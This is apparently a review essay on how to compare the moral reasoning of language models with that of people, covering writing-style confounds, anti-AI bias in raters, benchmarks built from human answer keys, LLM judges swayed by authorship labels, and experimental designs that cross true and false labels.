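*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, argues that the ratings reflect GPT-4's writing style rather than better moral reasoning. The original study's design allows for this explanation. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, even though the researchers had asked GPT-4 to be brief. The researchers corrected grammar in both sets of answers and cut phrases like "in my opinion", but they kept other differences in wording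 because they wanted typical GPT-4 answers.

Aharoni and colleagues had already conceded in their paper that style and content may be hard to separate, since readers use word choice to work out what a message means and how good it is. They suggested matching the length of the answers more closely, or even asking people and models to respond with drawings.

Tone also affects how people see a chatbot's morals. In PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, a researcher who studied chatbots' replies to moral dilemmas says that an AI's trustworthiness depends on whether its style suits the situation, and that neither the warmest nor the most professional-sounding AI is necessarily the most trustworthy. If so, an evaluator can't correct for good prose by subtracting a fixed amount from an answer's rating.

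The objection applies especially to comparisons with students, because a fluent machine has an advantage over people who write a few sentences for a class. Comparing the machine with a professional writer removes much of that advantage.

### An expert as the comparison

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared moral answers from GPT models and people in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. In their first study, people rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those of ordinary Americans. In the second, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 participants rated advice by GPT-4o and by the columnist Appiah on 50 dilemmas from his column, *The Ethicist*. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but there was no significant difference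 in nuance.

The raters didn't know the source, so a dislike of machines could not easily have lowered GPT-4o's ratings. But Meincke and colleagues point out that some of the columns were published before the model's training cutoff. GPT-4o may therefore have learned from Appiah's answers to the same questions. They also argue that laypeople might miss subtle flaws in an argument.

Their own pilot study dealt with both problems. They used 20 columns published after GPT-4's release, and recruited scholars and clergy as well as MBA students and people online, none of whom knew which advice was whose. They also gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, so that differences in style would matter less.

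Some participants rated the advice for usefulness from 1 to 7. GPT-4's advice averaged 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.48, so there was no reliable difference. Others chose the more useful of two answers and picked GPT-4's in 57 percent of cases. The share was 60 percent among online participants, 56 percent among experts and 51 percent among MBA students, but only the online group's share was clearly above chance. Only 11 experts took part in this comparison, too few to tell whether experts differ from laypeople.

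The large lead over students had shrunk to a small one or none, as the style objection predicts. But Appiah presumably also reasons better about ethics than most students in an introductory course. Both the prose and the thinking differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the students' deficit.

In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution about this kind of research because the questions that readers send to *The Ethicist* are so difficult. Raters know the right verdict on armed robbery, but they have no such check when judging a hard dilemma, where an answer can sound wise even if it leaves out the most important consideration.

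### Guessing who wrote the answer

Once a study mentions AI, participants who don't suspect a machine are hard to find. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) told their 230 participants from the start that some answers came from AI, and paid them five cents for each source they identified correctly. They had already described the data in a preprint, *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), so the two papers count as one body of evidence.

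The answers came from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5, davinci-002 and davinci-003. All responded to 60 scenarios with a yes or no and a short justification. Some scenarios had no moral stakes, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were "impersonal" dilemmas, like whether to divert the trolley, or "personal" ones, like whether to push someone off the footbridge.

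In the first two experiments, 153 new participants each read about 45 answers, roughly half of them by AI. They identified the source correctly 64 percent of the time when the AI was davinci-002 and 71 percent when it was davinci-003, the more advanced model, perhaps because davinci-003 tended to repeat the wording of the question.

Participants also said whether they agreed with each verdict and each justification, and the researchers averaged the two. The next table gives the difference in agreement as Cohen's d, first by who actually wrote the answers and then by who participants thought wrote them.

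| Scenarios | By true source | By guessed source |
|---|---|---|
| No moral stakes | Favors humans, 0.58 | Favors humans, 0.67 |
| Impersonal dilemmas | No reliable difference, 0.19 | Favors humans, 0.31 |
| Personal dilemmas | Favors AI, 0.49 | Favors humans, 0.50 |

In the personal dilemmas, people agreed more with answers that AI had written but less with answers they thought AI had written. Both can be true because people guessed the source wrong about a third of the time. Garcia and colleagues describe this as a tendency to like the machine's answers while denying that it wrote them.

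The researchers suggest that people preferred the AI's answers to personal dilemmas because these seemed more carefully reasoned, but the verdicts may explain the preference just as well. Davinci-003's answers were even less favorable than the human respondents' to sacrificing someone in a personal dilemma, which people usually reject. Its lead in agreement was 0.67, while davinci-002, which the researchers describe as more utilitarian, had an unreliable lead of 0.31. An answer that opposes pushing the bystander will win agreement from most raters whatever reasons it gives, and a score that averages verdict and justification can't separate the two.

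### Words that count lives

To find out what people disliked, Garcia and colleagues trained a program to predict from the words in each answer whether participants would agree with it. Words like "lives", "save" and "deaths" predicted disagreement, while "murder" predicted agreement. The researchers conclude that participants tended to reject cost–benefit reasoning, possibly because they expected AI to favor it.

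This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Those words turn up most often in answers to personal dilemmas, where people approve least of the proposed act. They also appear in refusals, such as "you can't kill someone even to save five lives". The researchers didn't classify the answers as utilitarian or not, so the program may have partly learned to recognize the dilemma rather than the reasoning.

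The same kind of vocabulary also made participants suspect that a machine had written an answer, although neither model was more utilitarian than the human respondents. Participants already believed that machines calculate, as people did in the experiments on moral advisers. But people don't always find utilitarian reasoning cold. In the chatbot research that PsyPost describes, people saw slightly more moral emotion in a chatbot that accepted harm to one person to save several than in one that refused, perhaps because they took its answer as concern for the people it would save.

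### Rewriting the machine's answers

A third experiment by Garcia and colleagues, with 77 participants, is relevant to the style objection. The researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite davinci-002's answers in simple language, with fewer than 120 characters and an occasional spelling mistake. Participants then found the AI harder to identify, with accuracy below 60 percent in the personal dilemmas, though still above chance.

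People no longer favored davinci-002's responses to personal dilemmas once the answers were rewritten to look more human. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the quality of the language had helped the AI. But davinci-002's lead was not reliable before the rewriting, so its disappearance is weak evidence. Shortening an argument to one or two short sentences also removes some of its content.

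Another result counts against the objection, at least in its simplest form. Length, typing errors and the use of "I" affected who participants thought had written an answer, but with one exception these features did not predict whether participants agreed with it. People seem able to agree with a point without admiring how it is written. But Aharoni and colleagues also asked which author was more intelligent or virtuous, and polished writing may matter more for those questions than for agreement.

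None of this evidence separates the effect of style from the effect of content. An experiment that did so would need to present the same moral argument once in a typical student's style and once in a typical chatbot's, and also present different arguments in the same style.

### Why a guess is not a label

Garcia and colleagues use the term "anti-AI bias" for the gap in ratings between answers people guessed came from a machine and those they guessed came from a person. The gap may arise because people decide that a machine wrote an answer and then hold this against it, which is the natural reading, or because they dislike an answer and then attribute it to a machine.

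In a hypothetical example, a participant reads 100 answers without thinking about who wrote them, and agrees with 50 and disagrees with 50. The participant also thinks AI is bad at ethics, so when guessing the sources, they attribute 30 of the 50 answers they disliked to AI, but only 20 of the 50 they liked.

| Participant's guess | Agrees | Disagrees | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 20 | 30 | 40% |
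| Human | 30 | 20 | 60% |

The result is a 20-point gap in agreement, even though the supposed source didn't change the participant's judgment of any answer. The gap would be the same if the participant had guessed the source first and judged the answers afterward.

Something in the text can also make a reader both disagree with an answer and guess that a machine wrote it. Someone who sees the words "saving five lives outweighs" might disagree because they reject the calculation and, separately, guess that a machine wrote it because they think machines calculate. Their rating adds to the apparent bias against machines even if they would have disagreed just as firmly with a human author.

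Garcia and colleagues leave open whether participants' guesses about the source came before or after their preferences. They write that belief about the source influences agreement, but they also propose that participants felt uncomfortable about preferring an AI's judgment and so attributed it to a human, which would mean the preference came first. Paying for correct guesses gave participants a reason to guess carefully, but it didn't stop them from using their own disapproval as a clue.

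The gap can also come out too small. When AI wrote half of the answers and people identify each source correctly 71 percent of the time, AI wrote 71 percent of the answers they attribute to it and 29 percent of those they attribute to humans. If the AI's answers would win 10 points more agreement on content alone, the answers attributed to AI start with a lead of 42 percent (71 minus 29) of those 10 points, or about 4 points. A real bias of 4 points against AI would cancel that lead, and the researcher would see no gap.

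Something like this may have happened with davinci-003. For personal dilemmas, the gap in ratings by guessed source was 0.84 in the davinci-002 experiment but only 0.11, and not reliable, in the davinci-003 experiment. People both liked davinci-003's answers more and recognized them more often, so the smaller gap doesn't show that participants were prejudiced against one model and not the other.

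### Labels assigned at random

Researchers can avoid these problems by randomly assigning what each participant learns about the source, so that people's opinions of an answer can't affect its label. Meincke and colleagues did this in the experiment where naming the sources raised the share choosing Appiah's advice by about 7 percentage points. Put another way, hiding the names raised the odds of choosing GPT-4's advice by 38 percent (confidence interval 10 to 73 percent).

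Participants also rated each piece of advice from 1 to 7. These averages follow from the estimates in the paper:

| What participants saw | GPT-4's advice | Appiah's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice without sources | 5.05 | 4.94 |
| Advice with sources | 4.90 | 5.18 |
| Change | −0.15 | +0.24 |

Raters scored the two about equally when they didn't see the names, but scored Appiah's advice 0.28 points higher when they did. Showing the names shifted the comparison by about 0.4 points in Appiah's favor, or a quarter of a standard deviation.

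More than half of that shift came from a higher rating for Appiah, although the evidence for this split is weaker than the evidence for the total. Garcia and colleagues cite a similar result for advertisements and other persuasive writing, where revealing the source narrowed the gap between human and AI work without lowering ratings of the AI work. So part of the apparent penalty for machines may come from people giving higher ratings to work they know is human.

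Part of the estimated effect may also be a bonus for expertise, since the label identified a human expert, not just a human. The labels were always true, so nobody read GPT-4's advice under Appiah's name or the reverse. The estimate applies better to the choice between a well-known ethicist and a chatbot than to people and machines in general.

This quarter of a standard deviation is smaller than the 0.31 to 0.67 that Garcia and colleagues found for guessed sources. It is plausible that guesses exaggerate the bias, but this comparison doesn't prove it. Garcia and colleagues calculated their effects from each participant's average over many answers. Such averages vary less than single ratings, so the same difference produces a larger Cohen's d. The two studies also asked different questions about different texts.

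Participants also trusted AI advisers less than human advisers in the experiments by Myers and Everett and by Landes and colleagues, although the two kinds of adviser were equally persuasive in the experiments by Landes and colleagues.

### What raters can still guess

Hiding the source works best when raters don't suspect that a machine is involved. In the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, only seven of the 286 participants suspected this, so a penalty for machines could have had almost no effect on the average rating. Many more people have since become used to the way chatbots write, so a researcher today couldn't count on so few participants being suspicious.

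When the source is hidden but raters know that some of the answers are by AI, they still penalize the answers they guess are by AI. If a guess affects a rating as much as a label does, and raters are 71 percent accurate about both sources, the penalty falls on 71 percent of the AI's answers and 29 percent of the human answers. The comparison between AI and human answers therefore still includes 42 percent of the penalty.

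| Accuracy of guesses | Part of the penalty that remains |
|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 0% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 64% (davinci-002) | 28% |
| 71% (davinci-003) | 42% |
| 100% (same as showing labels) | 100% |

If raters are on the lookout for AI, blind rating would therefore remove a little more than half of the penalty for a model as recognizable as davinci-003. It could remove more, because a rater who only half suspects a machine may react less strongly than one who has read a label, and because most raters aren't paid to guess the source.

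Accuracy also depends on which people the machine is compared with. Participants could tell GPT-4 from undergraduates, but Meincke and colleagues cite an earlier study by Howe and colleagues (2023) in which people could not distinguish ChatGPT's advice from that of professional columnists. The penalty for the same model can therefore be almost zero in one blind test and substantial in another, just because the human writers differ.

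Guesses about the source can still bias ratings when they are often wrong. In the experiments by Garcia and colleagues, talk of saving lives made participants suspect that an answer came from AI. If that suspicion lowers ratings, a person who reasons this way will lose points for sounding like a machine, while a model whose answer doesn't weigh the number of lives saved may not. Such a test could be unfair to utilitarian answers from both people and machines, even if it is fair to machines on average.

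Even when raters can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote an answer, its length, fluency and tone can still affect their ratings, as can their own moral opinions. Hiding the source also makes raters apply their standard for people, so they may forgive a white lie about a poor speech that they would hold against a chatbot. To find out whether people would accept the answer from a chatbot, an evaluator has to tell raters that a chatbot wrote it.

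## Benchmarks and automatic judges built from human answers

Many moral benchmarks score a model by how closely it agrees with stored human answers, rather than by having people rate its responses. Hiding the source of a response doesn't help, because any difference in the standards people apply to humans and machines is already in the stored answers. The score can therefore depend on whether people had a person or a machine in mind when they answered.

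In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them (75 percent), researchers compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgments of crowdworkers or experts. In all but eight of the 69 papers, researchers gave the models problems that a human would face.

### Who acts and what people judged

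In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, members of the public judged how self-driving cars should act in dilemmas such as whether to protect passengers or pedestrians, so its answer key consists of norm judgments about a machine. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) put the same scenarios to chatbots. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), larger models broadly share people's preferences but express them almost without exception, while people's answers are more mixed.

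Close agreement with this key shows that a model's answers match people's views about cars. Those views may not apply to a chatbot, which can ask questions, explain itself or decline to answer.

Benchmarks of everyday ethics are mostly about people. ETHICS, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, includes first-person statements, such as one in which someone claims to deserve community service instead of jail. The speaker in these statements is plainly human. Other researchers take their cases from "Am I The Asshole", a Reddit forum where users describe a personal conflict and other members vote on who was in the wrong. The members are judging what a person has already done, and their votes probably mix how wrong the act was with how much the person is to blame.

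Answer keys built from human answers are suitable for testing whether a model can predict what people think of other people, but less suitable for testing whether the model itself behaves as it should. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) points out that these evaluations put the model in the role of a human agent, and argues that conclusions about human agency may not apply to AI.

| Test | Who acts | What people judged or chose |
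|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | A self-driving car | What the car should do |
| ETHICS, first-person items | A person | Whether the person's act or claim is acceptable |
| "Am I The Asshole" | A person | Who was in the wrong |
| Kidney allocation | Nobody named | Which patient gets the kidney |

### Choosing who gets a kidney

The last row refers to a comparison in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), presented in June at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Respondents chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The human answers came from three earlier studies of people with no specified medical training. The paper compares them with answers from nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

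In one comparison, people and models chose one patient from each of 14 pairs. The patients in a pair differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. Each model went through the set 60 times. The models usually agreed with most people in favoring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but they didn't always agree about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favor the patient with fewer dependents.

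The models' answers also varied much less than people's. About 17 percent of people's answers differed from the most common human choice. For the eight models with reported figures, 0.2 to 6 percent of answers differed from the model's own most common choice.

A second comparison tested how people and models weigh one trait against another. Most people gave age more weight than drinking, while many models gave drinking more weight. People also made exceptions, such as choosing an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek chose the younger patient regardless of drinking or health.

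The third comparison used some pairs of patients with an obvious answer and others that divided opinion. When more than 90 percent of people agreed, the models usually chose the same patient. In the disputed cases, most models often chose the patient whom most people had rejected. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life gained and to how much the patient could work afterward, and less to time on the waiting list.

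Respondents could flip a coin instead of choosing. People did this in nearly all the scenarios, but models rarely did. Replacing the coin with an option such as "I need more information" made little difference.

Some of these results depend on how the researchers ran the test. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking ahead of age when they could see their earlier answers, but age ahead of drinking when they couldn't. The models' tendency to avoid flipping a coin varied less.

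Training on human answers made the models' decisions more like people's. The researchers trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on other decisions by the same people. One model's accuracy rose from 58 to 77 percent when flipping a coin was not an option. When it was an option, the trained models flipped coins more often, but usually in cases where the person had made a choice instead.

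Respondents were asked to choose who should receive the kidney, but weren't told who was making the decision. People answered for themselves and were not asked which patient an AI should choose. The results are good evidence that these models chose differently from people. To conclude that the models didn't choose as people want an AI to choose, one must also assume that people want an AI to choose as they would.

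That assumption matters most for the coin flip. In *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State news article (Fetzer, 2026), Hosseini suggests that people may express indecision because they don't want to accept agency. If they flip a coin to avoid feeling responsible for a death, a hospital has little reason to make its software do the same. But Kneer and Viehoff found that people wanted an AI to choose fairness over total welfare more often than they wanted a human to. People might therefore want an AI to flip the coin even more often than they do themselves.

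### One model and two answer keys

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, describe one common goal of moral benchmarks as predicting

P(j | q, π)

This is the distribution of judgments j that a population π would give on a question q. The formula has no separate term for the agent, so the question has to specify the agent. "What should the nurse do?" and "What should the AI do?" are different questions and may have different distributions. Researchers create a mismatch when they ask a model "What should you do?" and score its answer against what people said the nurse should do.

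In an invented example, 60 percent of people say a human should perform a certain act, and 75 percent say a machine should. The table shows how far three models' answers are from each answer key.

| How often the model answers "yes" | Key about a human (60%) | Key about a machine (75%) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0 points | 15 points too low |
| 75% of the time | 15 points too high | 0 points |
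| Always | 40 points too high | 25 points too high |

The model in the middle row does exactly what people want from a machine, yet it appears 15 points misaligned under the human key. The model in the top row appears perfect under that key. Training on the human key would push the middle model toward the top one, and so away from what people want.

Many benchmarks use only the majority answer as the key. This hides the asymmetry on most questions but can reverse the correct answer where opinion is closely divided. In the example above, both majorities say "yes", so a model that answers "yes" 75 percent of the time scores 75 percent under either key. But suppose 45 percent of people favor the act for a human and 60 percent favor it for a machine. A model that always answers "yes" then scores zero under the human key and 100 percent under the machine key.

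Real gaps may be smaller than 15 points. In Chen and Xie's version of the mine story, a model that exactly matched people's "should" answers about the robot would differ from the answer key for the repairman by 5.6 points, which could be due to chance, and from the key for the engineers by 13.4 points. Here, it matters more whether people are judging the machine or its designers than whether they are judging the machine or a person.

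A model's answers also depend on which question it is asked. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) used dilemmas about reporting someone's crime, varying how serious the crime was and how close the people were to each other. Models were asked to judge what would be morally right, predict what people would do, and decide what they themselves would do. The three sets of answers differed substantially, so a model could match an answer key on one question and miss it on another.

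An answer key built from people's judgments of human whistleblowers would also penalize a model for following its developer's rules. Claude, for example, could lose points for following Anthropic's current rule against reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization.

### Recent objections to human baselines

Much recent work criticizes using human answers as an answer key, but mostly for reasons unrelated to whether a person or a machine is acting. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, so there may be no single correct answer. Different ways of combining people's judgments also produce different answer keys, and the combined judgments can contradict each other. The researchers would rather test whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it can justify them, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether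 its mistakes are reasonable.

This proposal would make some asymmetries harmless. If 60 percent of people favor an act for a human and 75 percent favor it for a machine, both "yes" and "no" may be reasonable answers for either agent, and a model would then not be penalized for giving either one. But the proposal doesn't help when the range of acceptable answers differs between humans and machines, for example if a white lie is acceptable from a friend but not from a chatbot.

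Of the critics discussed here, Snoswell and colleagues come closest to asking who the agent is. They count how many papers use a human viewpoint and note that when a model fails to do what it ought to, its user or developer may be to blame. But they don't ask whether a model ought to do the same as a person.

In *Nature* in 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues proposed a roadmap for testing the moral competence of AI models. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site, they distinguish moral performance, or producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, or producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. A model trained on the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them could perform well without being competent. The researchers therefore want questions that weren't in the models' training data, asked in several wordings and formats.

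They also propose changing details within each question, some morally relevant and some not, to see whether a model responds only to the relevant ones. For example, it matters whether a lie is part of a surprise party, but not whether someone tells it on a Monday. The agent's identity could be one of these details, but an evaluator would first have to decide whether it is relevant. UAB Reporter's account covers differences between cultures and between areas of life, but not differences between human and machine agents.

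*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) raises the more practical problem that people taking online surveys may use AI to answer them. It cites estimates that 30 to 90 percent of responses may be fraudulent or otherwise compromised, and research suggesting that even 3 to 7 percent can distort the results. If chatbots answered some of the questions about what a robot should do, the answer key would contain the chatbots' views as well as people's.

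Their own test checks for consistency, so it doesn't need a human answer key. They had GPT-5.4 generate short moral scenarios, selected 1,000 of them, and checked whether eight models still identified the same morally relevant features when the scenarios came with irrelevant details or unrelated text. The models listed different numbers of features, but the content stayed similar. This shows that the models weren't easily distracted, but not that they had identified the right features. The test also can't show whether a model should respond in the same way when a machine replaces the person in a scenario.

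### Rubrics written by philosophers

Some benchmarks score a model's reasoning as well as its verdict. *MoReBench* (2025) has 1,000 moral dilemmas, and philosophers wrote a rubric for each one, listing points a good answer should include or avoid. An automatic judge checks the model's answer against each point. Strong models satisfied only about 60 to 75 percent of these rubrics.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these scores are low partly because of the rubrics. They asked models to write a rubric for each dilemma, as the philosophers had done. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, rubrics by three leading models covered 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' points, although the same models' ordinary answers had scored only 68 to 72 percent. A list has room for more points than an essay, so a model that leaves a point out of its answer may still have identified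 it.

Zhu and Lazar also found that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. Under MoReBench's own instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include, but 44 percent of the 11,450 criteria they checked did not. After language models rewrote those criteria to be more general, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3 percent.

Some of this increase would probably have happened even if the original criteria had been fair, because more general criteria are easier to satisfy. The rewriting also relied on language models' judgment, and they might favor their own way of making a point. Still, the result shows that the wording of a rubric can change a score by 18 points while the answers stay the same. Zhu and Lazar add that no humans wrote answers for comparison, so nobody knows whether 60 percent is above or below the human level.

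The agent's identity could affect what belongs in a rubric, but it is not part of their argument. In some MoReBench cases an AI advises someone, and in others it makes the decision itself. A philosopher might expect an AI that makes the decision to consider whether it has the authority to act, which a human in charge might not need to do. A rubric that leaves this out would apply the human standard to the AI, just as a stored verdict about a person does.

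### When a language model is the judge

Language models now often replace human raters in scoring other models' answers. If a model used this way has learned from human writing to hold people and machines to different moral standards, it could apply those standards in its scores.

Few studies have tested this directly. In one that did, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 accounts of the same crashes with either a human or a machine driving. They wrote a new story for their third experiment, so that the models couldn't have learned people's answers to it. A supermarket's vehicle swerves to avoid a car that suddenly changes lanes, and kills a pedestrian. The researchers put the story to 259 Chinese adults and, in more than 100 separate chats for each version, to each model. These are the average ratings of blame from 1 to 10:

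| Who judged | Human driver | Machine driver | Extra blame for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.24 | 6.73 | 1.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 | 2.92 |

GPT-4's gap was about twice as large as people's. Cohen's d exaggerates the difference to a factor of five (3.05 against 0.59) because repeated chats with one model vary much less than answers from different people.

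Another difference is that the question about the human driver covered only the driver, while the question about the machine covered the driving system and its manufacturer together. Some of the extra blame may therefore have been for the manufacturer.

The second experiment avoided this problem by asking about the car alone. In its four stories, bad luck, such as a tree falling in front of the car, caused the accident. GPT-4 rated the driverless car's action as slightly more harmful and less right than the human driver's, by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it rated the car's action as less intentional and, in two stories, held the car less responsible. GPT-3.5 held the car less responsible in all four. In the original research by Hidalgo and colleagues, Americans had judged the driverless car's action more intentional and the car more responsible.

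The models' answers showed the same asymmetry as people's on some questions and the reverse on others, so an evaluator can't assume that an automatic judge has the same asymmetry as the people it replaces. Chu and colleagues collected these answers in 2023 and tested only judgments about driving, so current models may respond differently, especially when judging other chatbots.

An automatic judge's ratings might also stay the same when the agent in a scenario changes. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that changing a few words in a moral scenario often altered people's ratings but not the models'. People considered it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than wrongfully convicted ones, while models rated the two campaigns about the same. A judge that rates these campaigns alike could also give the same rating when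 an AI replaces a nurse. That would be a problem only if the evaluator wanted to apply a standard specific to machines.

More studies have examined how judges respond when told who wrote a text. Such label effects don't show how a judge would treat an AI character in the text. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and language models chose between human and AI passages. People chose the AI passage 47.8 percent of the time with the correct labels and 61.5 percent with the labels swapped. The models also favored whichever passage had the human label, even when the labels were simply "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

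Labels can influence automatic judges even when the texts come from the same source. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes a test in which one language model wrote two summaries, but the labels attributed one to a language model and the other to an older kind of system. Compared with blind judging, the labels shifted verdicts toward the summary with the more favorable label by 29 to 51 percentage points, depending on the judge.

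A particular model's name may also affect judges' scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models scored sets of story requirements that models had selected from a shared list. The judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own and lower scores to those labeled as another model's, regardless of which model had made them. Without labels, the judges no longer favored their own selections.

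But not every judge favors itself. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Anthropic's model gave texts higher scores when they had a rival's label, while Google's gave them lower scores. The size of the effect also depended on the text, so no single correction would work for all judges.

Developers often check an automatic judge by comparing its scores with human ratings. Kilov and colleagues cite research in which strong judges agreed with people's preferences more than 80 percent of the time on general benchmarks. High agreement can't rule out that a judge applies different standards to people and machines, because the human raters may do the same. If both take points off an answer because an AI wrote it, their scores will agree and the judge will look reliable.

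## Designing a comparison that separates the act from the agent

To compare a model's ethics with a person's, an evaluator has to separate what the agent said or did from who people think the agent is. Most of this work comes before anyone rates anything, because a vague question or a badly chosen text is hard to fix afterward.

### The standard and the wording

The evaluator first decides whether the test is about how a person should act, how an AI should act, or how a designer should program an AI. Each question then has to make that choice clear. If raters are asked "Is it acceptable to tell the patient's wife?", one may imagine a doctor and another a friend or a chatbot. An evaluator testing how an AI should act could instead ask "Should the hospital's chatbot tell the patient's wife?"

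Raters may also judge someone other than the agent who acts. In the mine story used by Chen and Xie, for example, the robot acts, but raters may judge its engineers. Each item in a test of advice should therefore state who gives the advice, what the adviser knows, who acts on the advice, and whose conduct the rater is judging.

Extra details can change the answers, as the mention of the engineers did, so both versions of an item should include the same details. If the hospital trained the chatbot in one version, it should have trained the nurse in the other. Results from such specific items may not generalize. For example, a result about a hospital's chatbot may not hold for a tutoring program. Specific items also can't make the two agents fully alike, because readers know that a hospital can dismiss a nurse and copy a program.

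### Giving each text both labels

If raters see only correct labels, the evaluator can't tell whether they are reacting to the text or the label. To separate the two, the evaluator can show each text under both labels. Some raters are told that a chatbot wrote the chatbot's answer, and others are told that a professional wrote it. The same is done with the professional's answers.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, used this design with 65 medical questions that patients had posted on an online forum. Each of 1,454 participants read one question with an answer by either a physician or ChatGPT, and rated the answer's empathy from 1 to 5. These were the averages:

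| Who wrote the answer | Labeled as a chatbot's | Labeled as a physician's | Effect of the chatbot label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.30 | 3.65 | −0.35 |
| Physician | 2.33 | 2.58 | −0.25 |
| ChatGPT's lead | 0.97 | 1.07 | −0.10 |

The text effect is ChatGPT's lead over the physicians, averaged across the two labels, or 1.02 points. The label effect is the average change that the chatbot label causes, or −0.30. The interaction, at the bottom right, is the difference between the label's effects on the two kinds of text, or −0.10. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, so there is no good evidence that the label lowered the scores of ChatGPT's answers more than those of the physicians' answers.

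If all the answers had been correctly labeled, ChatGPT would have led by 0.72 points (3.30 minus 2.58). A correctly labeled comparison always measures the sum of the text effect and the label effect, here 1.02 and −0.30. If ChatGPT's answers had been only 0.20 points better, the same label effect would have put them 0.10 points behind.

The interaction can be larger on other topics. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, people rated the quality of AI advice 0.47 standard deviations higher when it was labeled as an expert's than when it had no label, while changing the label on an expert's advice made little difference. An evaluator who measured the label effect on one kind of advice and applied it to the other would have been wrong.

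A third group that sees no label helps show whether raters are scoring machines lower or people higher. In *Label Over Logic* (2026), an experiment on how people judge flawed arguments, the average overall evaluation was 3.90 with a human label, 3.14 with an AI label and 3.02 with no label. Most of the gap between the two labels came from the human label raising the ratings.

An evaluator who only wants to measure the effect of the label can use the same texts throughout and change only the label. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* compared groups of 350 people who saw medical advice with different labels. They rated the advice as less empathic and less reliable when it was labeled as AI, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, but equally easy to understand. Advice attributed to a human working with AI was rated no better than advice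 attributed to AI alone. This design takes less work, but it can't show whether a model's advice is better than a person's.

### False labels and readers who doubt them

Half of the labels in a crossed design are false. Researchers therefore usually need approval from an ethics board and should tell participants the truth afterward. They should not use false labels with people seeking advice about their own lives, since those people might act on the advice.

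Comparing blind ratings with truthfully labeled ones avoids deceiving raters. In the second experiment of *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, AI responses scored 0.65 points higher than human ones when raters didn't know the source and 0.27 points higher when they did. Knowing the source reduced the gap by 0.38 points. But no rater saw a human response labeled as AI, so the experiment can't show how that label would have affected the ratings of human responses.

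If a professional and a chatbot independently reach the same short verdict, a researcher can truthfully attribute it to either of them. This works for recommendations such as "tell your sister", but not for whole letters of advice.

Labels also fail if people don't notice them. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) gave people relationship advice written by humans or GPT-4, under true or false labels. In their first experiment, 288 of 931 participants could not recall the label. In the second, the researchers repeated the label on every page with a small picture of a person or robot, and 103 of 616 could not recall it. Among the people who remembered, the human label raised ratings of overall quality by about 0.17 points on a 5-point scale in the first experiment and 0.31 in the second. Only the second effect was statistically reliable,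 so a weak label may have hidden a real effect in the first.

Researchers often exclude people who forget the label, but this can undo the random assignment. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and kept the 1,454 who passed three checks, one of which was to name the supposed author. Of these, 978 had seen the physician label and 476 the chatbot label. If the two groups started out equal, about 79 percent of the physician group and 38 percent of the chatbot group passed. Those who remained in the chatbot group may have been more attentive, or more willing to believe that a chatbot wrote the answer. Evaluators should therefore also report the results for everyone who received each label.

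Some people remember the label but doubt it. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment in which AI wrote every response. The more participants suspected that AI had edited a response labeled human, the less empathic they found it. This suspicion may weaken the label effect, but a response that seems cold may also make people suspicious. It is safer to wait until after the ratings to ask whether participants believed the label, and to report the answers without excluding people who doubted it.

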